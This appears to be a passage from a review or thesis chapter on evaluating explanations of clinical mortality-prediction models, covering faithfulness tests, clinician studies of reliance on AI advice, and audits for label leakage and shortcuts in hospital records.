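Explanations that vary between training runs can still be faithful, because one network may rely on the coma scores and another on the word "unresponsive" in the notes. A researcher can check for this by adding up the attributions of the coma scores and the word. If the total is stable while its parts vary, redundancy is the likely cause, and the display should show only the total. If the total also varies, as the vital signs' share did over van de Beld and colleagues' 25 training runs, the display should show it with a range.

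A randomisation test checks whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers and explains the network's output for the same patient again. If the ranking of the inputs barely changes, the explanation mostly reflects the data or the network's architecture. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that many methods that highlight parts of images produce explanations that do not depend on the underlying model.

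Gradient × input can rank features the same way with trained and random weights. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 3 standard deviations above average and her temperature is 0.1 standard deviations above average. Trained weights of 0.2 and 0.5 give attributions of 0.6 and 0.05, while random weights of 0.4 and 0.3 give 1.2 and 0.03. Heart rate ranks first both times because it is so abnormal.

The encoders and final layers of a fused model are worth randomising separately. Attention vector norms and ALTI stop at the language model's output, as does the attention rollout that Husmann and colleagues used, so randomising the final layers would not change these explanations. The highlighted words would stay the same even if the final layers ignored the notes completely. Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong.

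### Checking explanations against known answers

In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) developed a test of whether detailed attributions agree with the importance of whole modalities. They used four types of MRI scan of brain tumours and treated each type as a modality. Their network distinguished less aggressive from more aggressive tumours with 88% accuracy.

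They set every combination of scan types to zero, measured the accuracy each time and computed each scan type's Shapley value from these accuracies. For each of 16 explanation methods, they ranked the scan types by the sum of their positive attributions and used Kendall's τ to compare this ranking with the ranking by Shapley value.

Jin and colleagues also created artificial scans in which the tumour's shape matched the correct label in all scans of one type and in 70% of scans of another. The trained network could have used either type, so they tested it on scans in which the two disagreed. Its accuracy was 99% when the first type showed the correct shape and 0% when only the second did, so it relied on the first type alone. A faithful explanation should therefore highlight the tumour in that type of scan.

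The table shows five of the methods. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but keeps only positive signals, and LIME fits a simple model to predictions for altered copies of the input. The deletion score is the difference from random removal. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Ranking of scan types (τ) | Deletion score | Share of attribution on the tumour, artificial scans |
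|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Gradient × input ranked the scan types best, but it placed less than a quarter of its attribution on the tumour. An explanation can therefore correctly show that a model relied on the notes but still highlight the wrong words.

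The tests also favour different methods. LIME had the highest deletion score of all 16 methods but placed only 5% of its attribution on the tumour. The two tests used different networks and scans, which may explain part of the difference. The deletion test also suits LIME and sampled Shapley values because, like the test, they measure importance by removing parts of the image.

The ranking test needs two changes for notes, time series and static data. First, it should rank the modalities separately for each patient. Jin and colleagues derived one ranking from accuracy over the whole test set, but a correct explanation of a single prediction can differ from that ranking. With three modalities, a researcher can compute a patient's Shapley values from eight predictions, one for each subset of modalities. Second, the test should not rely on order alone, because three modalities have only six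 possible orders and a random explanation would match perfectly for about one patient in six.

Mesinovic and colleagues recommend testing explanations of clinical risk models on artificial data with known causes. For hospital records, researchers could keep the real notes and measurements but set the outcome by a rule, such as "death" whenever the last coma score is below 8. They could then insert an invented word into most of the notes of patients who "die". After training the model, they could change the score and the word separately to see which one it uses. A good explanation should identify the same one.

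### Agreement with human annotation

To test plausibility, Ravichandran and colleagues compared the highlighted words with the judgement of a final-year medical student. They selected 100 patients for whom the fused model predicted a higher risk than the model with only measurements, and 100 for whom it predicted a lower risk. The student marked the parts of the text that supported death or survival. The table shows how far the marked and highlighted tokens overlapped:

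| Model | Notes | Highlighted tokens that the student marked | Marked tokens that the explanation highlighted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Nursing | 14.1% | 20.4% | 0.166 |
| Text only | Admission | 6.4% | 9.0% | 0.075 |
| Concatenation | Nursing | 10.2% | 15.9% | 0.124 |
| Gated | Admission | 11.0% | 16.8% | 0.133 |

The agreement is very low and may be no better than chance. If the student marked 10% of all tokens, random highlighting would also be right about 10% of the time. Ravichandran and colleagues included a random comparison in the deletion test but not here, where it would show whether the agreement is better than chance. Fused models agreed less with the student than text-only models did, but only for nursing notes, a restriction the paper leaves out when it states this result.

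Part of the disagreement arises because the student often marked a condition only once, even if the note mentioned it several times, while the explanations highlighted the repeated mentions. If a note mentions pneumonia four times, and the student marks one mention and the explanation highlights all four, only one in four highlighted tokens counts as correct. F1 is then 0.4, even though both the student's marks and the explanation identify pneumonia as important.

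The student also marked some measured values in the text, which the explanations never did, and the explanations highlighted words such as "patient". In "no melena" (no black stools from internal bleeding), the student marked the whole phrase but the explanation highlighted only "melena". Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the low agreement to missed negations and to the models' difficulty distinguishing acute conditions from old ones.

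None of this shows that the explanations were unfaithful. The student marked what a clinician should use, but a model may use something else. The F1 score is the same whether the error is in the explanation or in the model, but deleting "no" from the note would help to tell which. If the predicted risk stays the same, the model ignores the negation, and the explanation has correctly revealed a dangerous error. If the risk rises sharply, the model uses the "no" and the explanation missed it.

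Ravichandran and colleagues list the five most important measured variables according to the explanations and the five most important according to the student. Both lists include the total coma score, the motor part of that score and oxygen saturation. Two lists of five drawn at random from the 17 variables would share at least three about 12% of the time, so the overlap is modest evidence of plausibility.

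A single annotator is also a weak standard. Jin and colleagues asked six neurosurgeons to rate how well the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement, and agreement between the raters was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The doctors tended to assume that the explanations were faithful and accepted or rejected a prediction according to how sensible its explanation looked. But plausibility scores based on tumour outlines overlapped widely for correct and incorrect predictions, so a sensible-looking explanation was a poor sign that the prediction was right.

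Making explanations more plausible can make them less faithful. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) explained a network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. They used a regression to estimate the contribution of each feature and each pair of features. They added penalties for explanations that contradicted medical knowledge, and three specialists refined these penalties until the explanations made medical sense.

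The penalties changed the explanations but not the network. If the network wrongly lowered the dose after a high glucose reading, a penalty could make the reading's contribution look positive and hide the error. The better agreement with experts that He and colleagues report is therefore not evidence that the explanations were more faithful.

### Effects on clinicians' accuracy

A useful explanation should improve decisions beyond what the prediction alone achieves. Four studies allow this comparison. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with similar images as an explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans in the same three stages.

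*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care physicians on diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. They saw either a prediction alone or one of three kinds of explanation, including text written by a language model. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 radiologists on 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. They worked alone or with GPT-4's diagnosis, which for some groups came with step-by-step reasoning or a list of alternatives.

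| Study | Improvement with the prediction alone | Improvement with prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolson and colleagues | 7.8 days less error | 9.2 days less error |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 5.2 percentage points | 6.0 percentage points |
| Xu and colleagues, language model's text | 25.8 percentage points | 17.7 percentage points |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 5.0 percentage points | 12.2 percentage points |

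Explanations made a statistically significant difference only in Spitzer and colleagues' study. In the first two studies, the explanations always came last, so practice could account for some of the small additional gain. In Xu and colleagues' study, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so the text may have done harm or made little difference, though it did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

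In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also made its diagnoses more accurate (80% against 75%), so up to 5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups could come from better advice rather than from the reasoning itself. An analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% without it, which was not a significant difference. This comparison has less power because it leaves out many of the cases in which the advice mattered.

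A clinician's experience may affect how much an explained recommendation helps. He et al. tested eight clinicians without help, with a recommended insulin dose, and with both the dose and its explanation. The system with explanations made junior clinicians' dosing significantly more accurate but barely changed that of senior clinicians. With only eight participants, this difference between junior and senior clinicians is uncertain.

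### Reliance on wrong advice

Average accuracy can hide the main danger, which is that a convincing explanation makes clinicians follow a wrong prediction. Researchers therefore need to measure reliance separately for correct and incorrect advice. Spitzer and colleagues report how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Each range covers cases in which the accompanying explanation was correct and cases in which it was not:

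| Format | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong advice more often than those who saw the list, but no more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better than the diagnosis-only group because they followed correct advice more often. The paper's conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians detect errors is therefore supported only in comparison with the list.

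Xu and colleagues also tested 623 people without medical training, who had to distinguish skin cancer from harmless moles. A language model's text raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong. A bare prediction raised it by 8.6 and lowered it by 14.6. If the model is right in a proportion *p* of cases, the average changes are

13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) with the text and 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*) without it.

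At the study's model accuracy of 83%, the text explanation gives a gain of 7.7 points, and the prediction alone gives about 4.7. The two gains are equal when the accuracy, *p*, is 0.58. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate model, adding explanations would do more harm than good below that accuracy.

In the same study, wrong predictions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. But without help the physicians named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that training protects against wrong advice. The protection also depended on timing, as the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points when they saw the prediction and the language model's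 text before making their own diagnosis.

The largest of these studies to involve hospital clinicians used written cases of acute respiratory failure. As The Hospitalist reports, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without them. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with standard predictions and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with deliberately biased predictions. Explanations did not prevent this loss of accuracy, even though they showed that the biased models used irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Even a faithful explanation is therefore of little use if clinicians do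 not notice the flaws it reveals.

Intensive care doctors may not examine an AI's explanations more closely when they need them most. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 doctors looked during simulated cases. The doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they paid no more attention to the explanations for unsafe recommendations than to those for safe ones. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians agreed with an AI's advice about hospital admission 86% of the time on average, including cases in which the AI was wrong.

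In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) found that showing 28 health professionals high confidence scores increased their trust in a breast cancer system but made them less accurate. This is another reason to check a mortality model's calibration before displaying a risk such as 0.62.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites more favourable results from an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which experts with highlighted images were more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Explanations can therefore improve judgement, but they do not always do so, as the studies by Jabbour, Nagendran and their colleagues show.

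### Time and clinicians' opinions

There is less evidence about how explanations affect the time users take. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, participants took 17.2 seconds per image when shown a prediction and 19.6 seconds when also shown an explanation, but the difference was not significant. Checking an explanation of two days of notes and measurements could take much longer than comparing a few images.

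Other studies examine which explanations clinicians prefer. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP values or no explanation. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026), clinicians preferred a heatmap showing SHAP values over time for predictions of whether a patient would need a breathing tube. These results can guide display design, but greater acceptance is harmful when the advice is wrong.

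Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are an unreliable measure of its effect. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the doctors looked at them. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, however, participants who called the explanations helpful also tended to improve with them. That study had only ten participants, so one or two people could have produced much of the correlation.

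### Notes and measurements in one explanation

None of these studies reports testing an explanation that attributes one prediction to both clinical notes and hourly measurements. Spitzer and colleagues combined text with scans, but their case descriptions averaged only 55 words. The study by He and colleagues used no notes, but its repeated glucose readings and other structured hospital data are closer to the time series in intensive care.

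A suitable experiment would show real intensive care records to clinicians randomly assigned to one of four conditions: no AI, the predicted risk, the risk with its explanation, or the risk with an explanation generated for another patient. The last condition matters because any explanation may increase confidence. If the mismatched explanation improved decisions as much as the correct one, clinicians would not be benefiting from the content. The cases should include enough wrong predictions to test whether clinicians reject them, and some in which the notes and measurements disagree.

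## Finding leaked answers and shortcuts with explanations

In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians followed biased predictions even when the explanations revealed the bias. Someone who audits a model before a hospital installs it has more time and can compare many patients. The auditor looks for leakage and shortcuts. Leakage is information in the input that gives away the outcome but would be unavailable or unusable at the time of prediction. Shortcuts are patterns that predict the outcome in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere.

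### The audit procedure

1. List the inputs with the highest attributions in each modality, both those that raise the risk and those that lower it.
2. Find out when each one entered the record and who already knew it.
3. Remove the suspicious ones from the training and test data.
4. Retrain the model.
5. Compare its performance and attributions with those of the first model. If another suspicious input has moved up the list, repeat the procedure.

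Retraining is useful here because the hospital wants to know how well a model would predict without leaked answers or shortcuts, although retraining is a drawback when testing an explanation's faithfulness.

For the second step, Bao, Jiang and colleagues apply a rule in *LeakBench* (2026), a set of checks for software that builds clinical models. An input counts as available if its time is no later than the time of prediction, and an input computed from several others is available only if all of them are. Checking only the names of inputs would miss a length of stay hidden inside an input called "risk score".

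When Bao and colleagues refitted models without the late inputs, AUPRC consistently changed more than AUROC. The earlier example of 2 deaths among 100 patients shows how this can happen. If a leak moves the two deaths from 5th and 10th place to 1st and 2nd, AUROC rises only from 0.94 to 1, while AUPRC rises from 0.20 to 1.

Suppose the invented patient's list includes the following inputs, and a discharge summary with a wrong date has slipped into her notes:

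| Input | Effect on logit | Entered the record | Who knew at hour 48 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "expired" | +0.6 | Day 6 | Nobody | Remove the whole summary |
| "DNR" | +0.3 | Hour 45 | Doctors and family | Depends on the purpose |
| "unresponsive" | +0.3 | Hour 40 | Her nurse | Keep |
| Nine pH measurements | +0.2 | By hour 48 | The doctors who ordered them | Depends on where the model will run |

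#### An audit of surgical notes

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, applied a version of this procedure to notes from 1,956 planned spine operations. Their model predicted whether a patient would go home the next day, which 438 did. They had already filtered the notes by date, but "discharge", "dc" and phrases about leaving soon still had some of the highest Shapley values. They masked the high-ranking words that also appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms, then retrained the model.

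| | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before masking | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| After masking | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Cho and colleagues conclude that the new model relies less on discharge terms and is better calibrated. Masking the same number of random words might have had a similar effect, but they did not test this. Recalibrating the first model might also have lowered its Brier score.

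The masking covered only words in the training notes. The retrained model still received "discharge" in the test notes, so its scores do not measure how well a model would predict without the word. The masking was also incomplete. In the paper's example, "Likely home tomorrow" becomes "Likely home" followed by a mask, which still suggests that the patient is about to leave.

The date filter may have created another leak. For patients who stayed longer, Cho and colleagues describe removing notes from the day before discharge onwards. The input could then include notes from days 1 and 2 for a patient who left on day 4, but never for one who left on day 1. Any mention of the second day after surgery would reveal that the patient stayed longer. Elsewhere the paper describes the input as notes from the day of surgery only, which would rule out this leak.

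Masking seemed to have a much larger effect in an earlier paper from the same group, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, which combined notes with structured data. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) found that three of four classifiers stopped predicting discharges at a threshold of 0.5 after masking, although their AUROCs stayed near 0.9. They warn that the masks may have removed legitimate signs that a patient was ready to leave. However, the baseline and masked results do not seem to come from comparable data. About 22% of patients went home the next day in the baseline results, but the precision reported after masking implies only about 4%. With so few discharges, a classifier might never predict one even without masking.

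### Words that state the outcome

In the standard mortality task, every patient is still in intensive care at hour 48, so a note from before then cannot truthfully report the patient's death. If "expired" has a high attribution and refers to the patient, the note's timestamp is wrong. The auditor should remove the whole note, not just the word, because the rest of it was written just as late. The auditor should also check the timestamps of similar notes.

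The context matters because "died" may refer to the patient's father, which is ordinary family history. Notes may also legitimately state the outcome if the model is meant to label finished stays, as with the ARDS model of Narain and colleagues. Its accuracy then measures how well it finds a recorded diagnosis, not how well it forecasts one.

### Entries filed after the event

An entry that did not exist at the time of prediction is always a fault in a model meant for live use, and static data can contain such entries too. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its mortality model for MIMIC-IV included, alongside age and sex, the total length of the intensive care stay, which is unknown until the patient leaves. The researchers removed the length of stay and replaced all their earlier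 results.

Diagnosis codes are a more common source of leakage, and staff finalise them only after discharge. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted death in hospital for 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV using only the codes from the same admission. Their three models had AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976. The leakage was visible in the importance rankings, where codes for do-not-resuscitate status and palliative care were among the top four in both tree-based models. Cardiac arrest and brain death had some of the largest weights in the logistic regression.

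Some codes describe chronic illnesses that doctors knew about from the start, so not all of this performance comes from leakage. The study also does not show how much the codes would add to a model that already has measurements and notes. Still, 37 of 92 MIMIC studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission used such codes.

Ramadan and colleagues advise using the time when the record system stored an entry. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) similarly treats each discharge summary in MIMIC-IV as available only from the later of its chart time and its storage time. *Towards unstructured mortality prediction with free-text clinical notes* (2019) assigned notes without a chart time to midnight on their chart date. If that means the start of the day, a note written at 6 p.m. is dated 18 hours too early.

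There is much less evidence on how late notes affect performance. *TWICE* (2026), a model that forecasts the course of intensive care stays, placed each note at the time of the service it described. For 10.15% of notes, this was before anyone had created the note. Moving every note to its filing time lowered the average AUROC of a simpler comparison model from 0.8444 to 0.8434, about the difference between two training runs. That model received no text, so the result is reassuring only about the timing of note types. None of these studies retrained a mortality model on MIMIC with and without late notes, so the size of their effect on mortality prediction there is unknown.

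### Recorded decisions

The terms "DNR", "extubation" and "weaning" record what staff have decided or done. They can make a prediction useless even if they are recorded before it is made. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of predicting death when staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to end treatment, by which point everyone at the bedside already expects the patient to die.

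Whether such an entry is a fault depends on what the score is used for. A manager estimating how many beds will be free next week can reasonably use a DNR order, because it helps predict what will happen. A doctor who wants to know whether more treatment could save the patient should not use it, because the order may itself limit treatment and so contribute to the death. Bakumenko and colleagues suggest that their mortality score could prompt earlier conversations about the goals of care. "DNR" is a poor input for that purpose because it usually means the conversation has already happened.

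Their examples of influential phrases include "poor prognosis", which raises the predicted risk, and "transfer to step-down", which lowers it. The first is a doctor's forecast, and the second is a decision that the patient needs less care. Both could help a colleague who has not read the notes, but the person who wrote them would learn nothing new.

The practical guide suggests one solution, which is to count contact with palliative care, as well as death, as the event to predict. The model then has to make its prediction before the decision, and its input must exclude anything recorded after that contact.

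A short observation window only partly prevents leakage. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) notes that comfort-care orders and the withdrawal of treatment near the end of a stay can reveal that a patient died, and treats the first 48 hours as safe from leakage. But a patient who dies at hour 52 may well have a comfort-care order within those first 48 hours.

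### The process of care

Whether staff order a test or leave a value unmeasured can reveal how worried they are. In a kidney model that Ravichandran and colleagues mention, the number of laboratory measurements in the previous month was a very useful input, perhaps because staff more often test patients who are getting worse.

The number of tests a patient has had is legitimate evidence if the model will run in the same hospital, under the same routines, and the count is known when the model makes its prediction. Relying on the count is a fault if the hospital wants to use the score to decide who needs tests. Patients whom staff have overlooked have few tests, so the model would give them low risk scores, although they are the ones it should find. Relying on the count is also a fault if the model is used in another hospital that orders the same tests for everyone.

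Documentation habits can have a similar effect. In one of the models that Ramadan and colleagues trained on diagnosis codes, superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code. They suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable. This is a guess, because the importance measure doesn't show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk.

### Height and weight

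In a harder case, Ravichandran and colleagues, who ran deletion tests on both words and measurements, noticed that height and weight were often missing and filled with default values. Their medical expert said neither variable influences death in intensive care, but when they retrained the LSTM without the two variables, its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.78 and its AUPRC from 0.42 to 0.38.

Several explanations could account for this:

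| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Weight reflects the patient's condition, such as fluid building up in the body | Shuffle the real weights among patients whom staff weighed | Performance falls |
| The gaps show which patients staff chose to weigh | Give the model only the observation masks for height and weight | Most of the lost performance returns |
| Height and weight stand in for sex and age | Add sex and age to both models | Removing height and weight no longer matters |
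| The difference is due to chance | Retrain both models ten times | The difference varies around zero |

Ravichandran and colleagues favour the first explanation, because staff may weigh patients repeatedly to monitor their fluid balance. They give the kidney model as a precedent for the second. The third is plausible because the 17 measured variables do not include sex or age.

Chance could also plausibly explain the drop of 0.04, since the paper gives no error ranges for these scores. For a similar LSTM tested on 2,448 patients, Bakumenko and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for AUPRC from 0.425 to 0.545, which is three times as wide as the drop. The uncertainty in the difference between the two models is probably smaller than this interval suggests, but the result still needs repeating.

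The possible reasons lead to different decisions. If weight reflects fluid balance, the expert was wrong and the variable should stay. If the gaps are responsible, the model relies on the hospital's routines. If the variables stand in for age and sex, the hospital should include age and sex directly so that they appear by name in explanations.

Height and weight were not among the five most important measured variables in the same study, so an auditor who looked only at the top of the list would not have examined them. The researchers became suspicious because of the high proportion of default values. An audit should therefore also check how often each variable is missing.

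### Comparing the safeguards

Researchers usually try to prevent leakage from notes before training. Husmann and colleagues hid each patient's last note. They call this a simple method and say it might lower their scores, but they did not measure its effect. Hiding the last note also removes useful information from survivors' records, and an earlier note can still mention a decision to limit treatment, such as the "dnr" in one of their examples.

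Li and colleagues deleted words such as "die" but kept every type of note, and "arrest" and "dnr/dni" still had high attributions. Deleting a few words removes direct statements of death but leaves the surrounding sentences, and it doesn't address notes with wrong times.

Excluding discharge summaries removes the documents most likely to describe the whole stay with hindsight. Hooman and colleagues excluded them when predicting 25 conditions, but doctors may still name a diagnosis in other notes. This could explain why the model's predictions of stroke-type disease depended heavily on text. In 2016, *Neural Document Embeddings for Intensive Care Patient Mortality Prediction* excluded discharge summaries and notes recorded after discharge. It otherwise used notes from the whole stay, so the input could still include notes from a patient's last hours.

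Ravichandran and colleagues instead kept the parts of discharge summaries that describe the patient's arrival. These could also reflect hindsight, but a model using only these parts had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.80 for nursing notes. A strong leak would probably have produced a higher score.

#### Removing sentences about metastasis

Rugolon and colleagues checked whether their cancer models relied on notes that already mentioned metastasis. They removed every sentence that contained "metastas" or a tumour stage such as "T2" or "M1", then repeated the testing. They do not describe retraining the models, so the experiment measures how much the existing models relied on these sentences.

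| Cancer | AUPRC with all sentences | AUPRC after removal | AUPRC with all sentences, five splits | AUPRC after removal, five splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.735 | 0.720 |
| Colon | 0.540 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.491 |
| Lung | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Prostate | 0.605 | 0.602 | 0.658 | 0.626 |

For breast and lung cancer, all five performance measures stayed the same to three decimal places. Rugolon and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but acknowledge that the test patients' notes may have contained no sentences to remove. In that case, the models received the same text twice, and the identical scores don't show what the models rely on. The number of removed sentences would show whether this happened. When the researchers used five different splits, the scores for both cancers did change.

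None of the differences across the five splits was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals are wide. For breast cancer, the interval for AUPRC after removal is 0.546 to 0.821, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The search pattern is also imprecise. As printed, it misses "Metastas" with a capital letter and other words for the spread of a cancer, and it matches "T4", which can mean a thyroid hormone. A more basic problem is that the models predict when a diagnosis code will appear, and Rugolon and colleagues acknowledge that codes can be delayed. If doctors discovered the metastasis weeks before anyone entered the code, the notes may describe new scans and treatments that reveal it without using the word. Moving the outcome to the date of the first mention would deal with this better than removing sentences.

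| Safeguard | Study | What can still get through | Measured effect on AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the last note | Husmann and colleagues | Earlier notes about decisions | Not reported |
| Delete words about dying | Li and colleagues | "Arrest", "dnr/dni", late notes | Not reported |
| Exclude discharge summaries | Hooman and colleagues | Diagnoses named in other notes | Not reported |
| Remove sentences before testing | Rugolon and colleagues | Other descriptions of the same finding | No change to a fall of 0.089 |
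| Mask words and retrain | Cho and colleagues | Meaning carried by neighbouring words | Fall of 0.03 |

Researchers should first filter notes by storage time, because this removes late information regardless of its wording. They can then exclude note types that do not suit the model's purpose. Deleting words is best kept for any leaks that remain, and researchers should count how many notes it changes.

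### Leaks spread over many words

An audit that starts from the highest attributions can miss a leak spread across many words. Suppose a discharge summary with the wrong date has 400 tokens, and the summary's past tense, headings and account of the stay lead each token to add 0.005 to the logit. Together the tokens add 2.0, enough to raise an average patient's risk from 0.13 to about 0.52. The word "unresponsive", with an attribution of 0.3, would rank far above all of them. Deleting the summary's 15 highest-ranked tokens would lower the logit by only 0.075.

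Noise can also easily hide such a leak. If each attribution has a random error of 0.02, that error is four times the effect of a single token. But independent errors largely cancel in a signed sum, so the total of 2.0 for the whole summary has a typical error of only 0.02 × √400 = 0.4. Auditors should therefore add up signed attributions by note, note type and section, as well as listing single words. Summing matters for ordinary notes too, because Ravichandran and colleagues found that highly attributed information was often spread widely across a document.

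Cho and colleagues masked only words from a list of suspicious terms prepared in advance, so their procedure could not remove a leak that nobody had anticipated.

Two further tests do not depend on attributions to words. One is to remove whole notes or types of notes and retrain the model. The other is to train a small model only on facts about the documentation, such as the number of notes, their types and lengths, and the time of the last one. If the small model predicts death almost as well as the full model, the text may add little beyond the hospital's documentation habits. The auditor must then determine whether those habits reflect the patient's condition at hour 48 or something that happened later.
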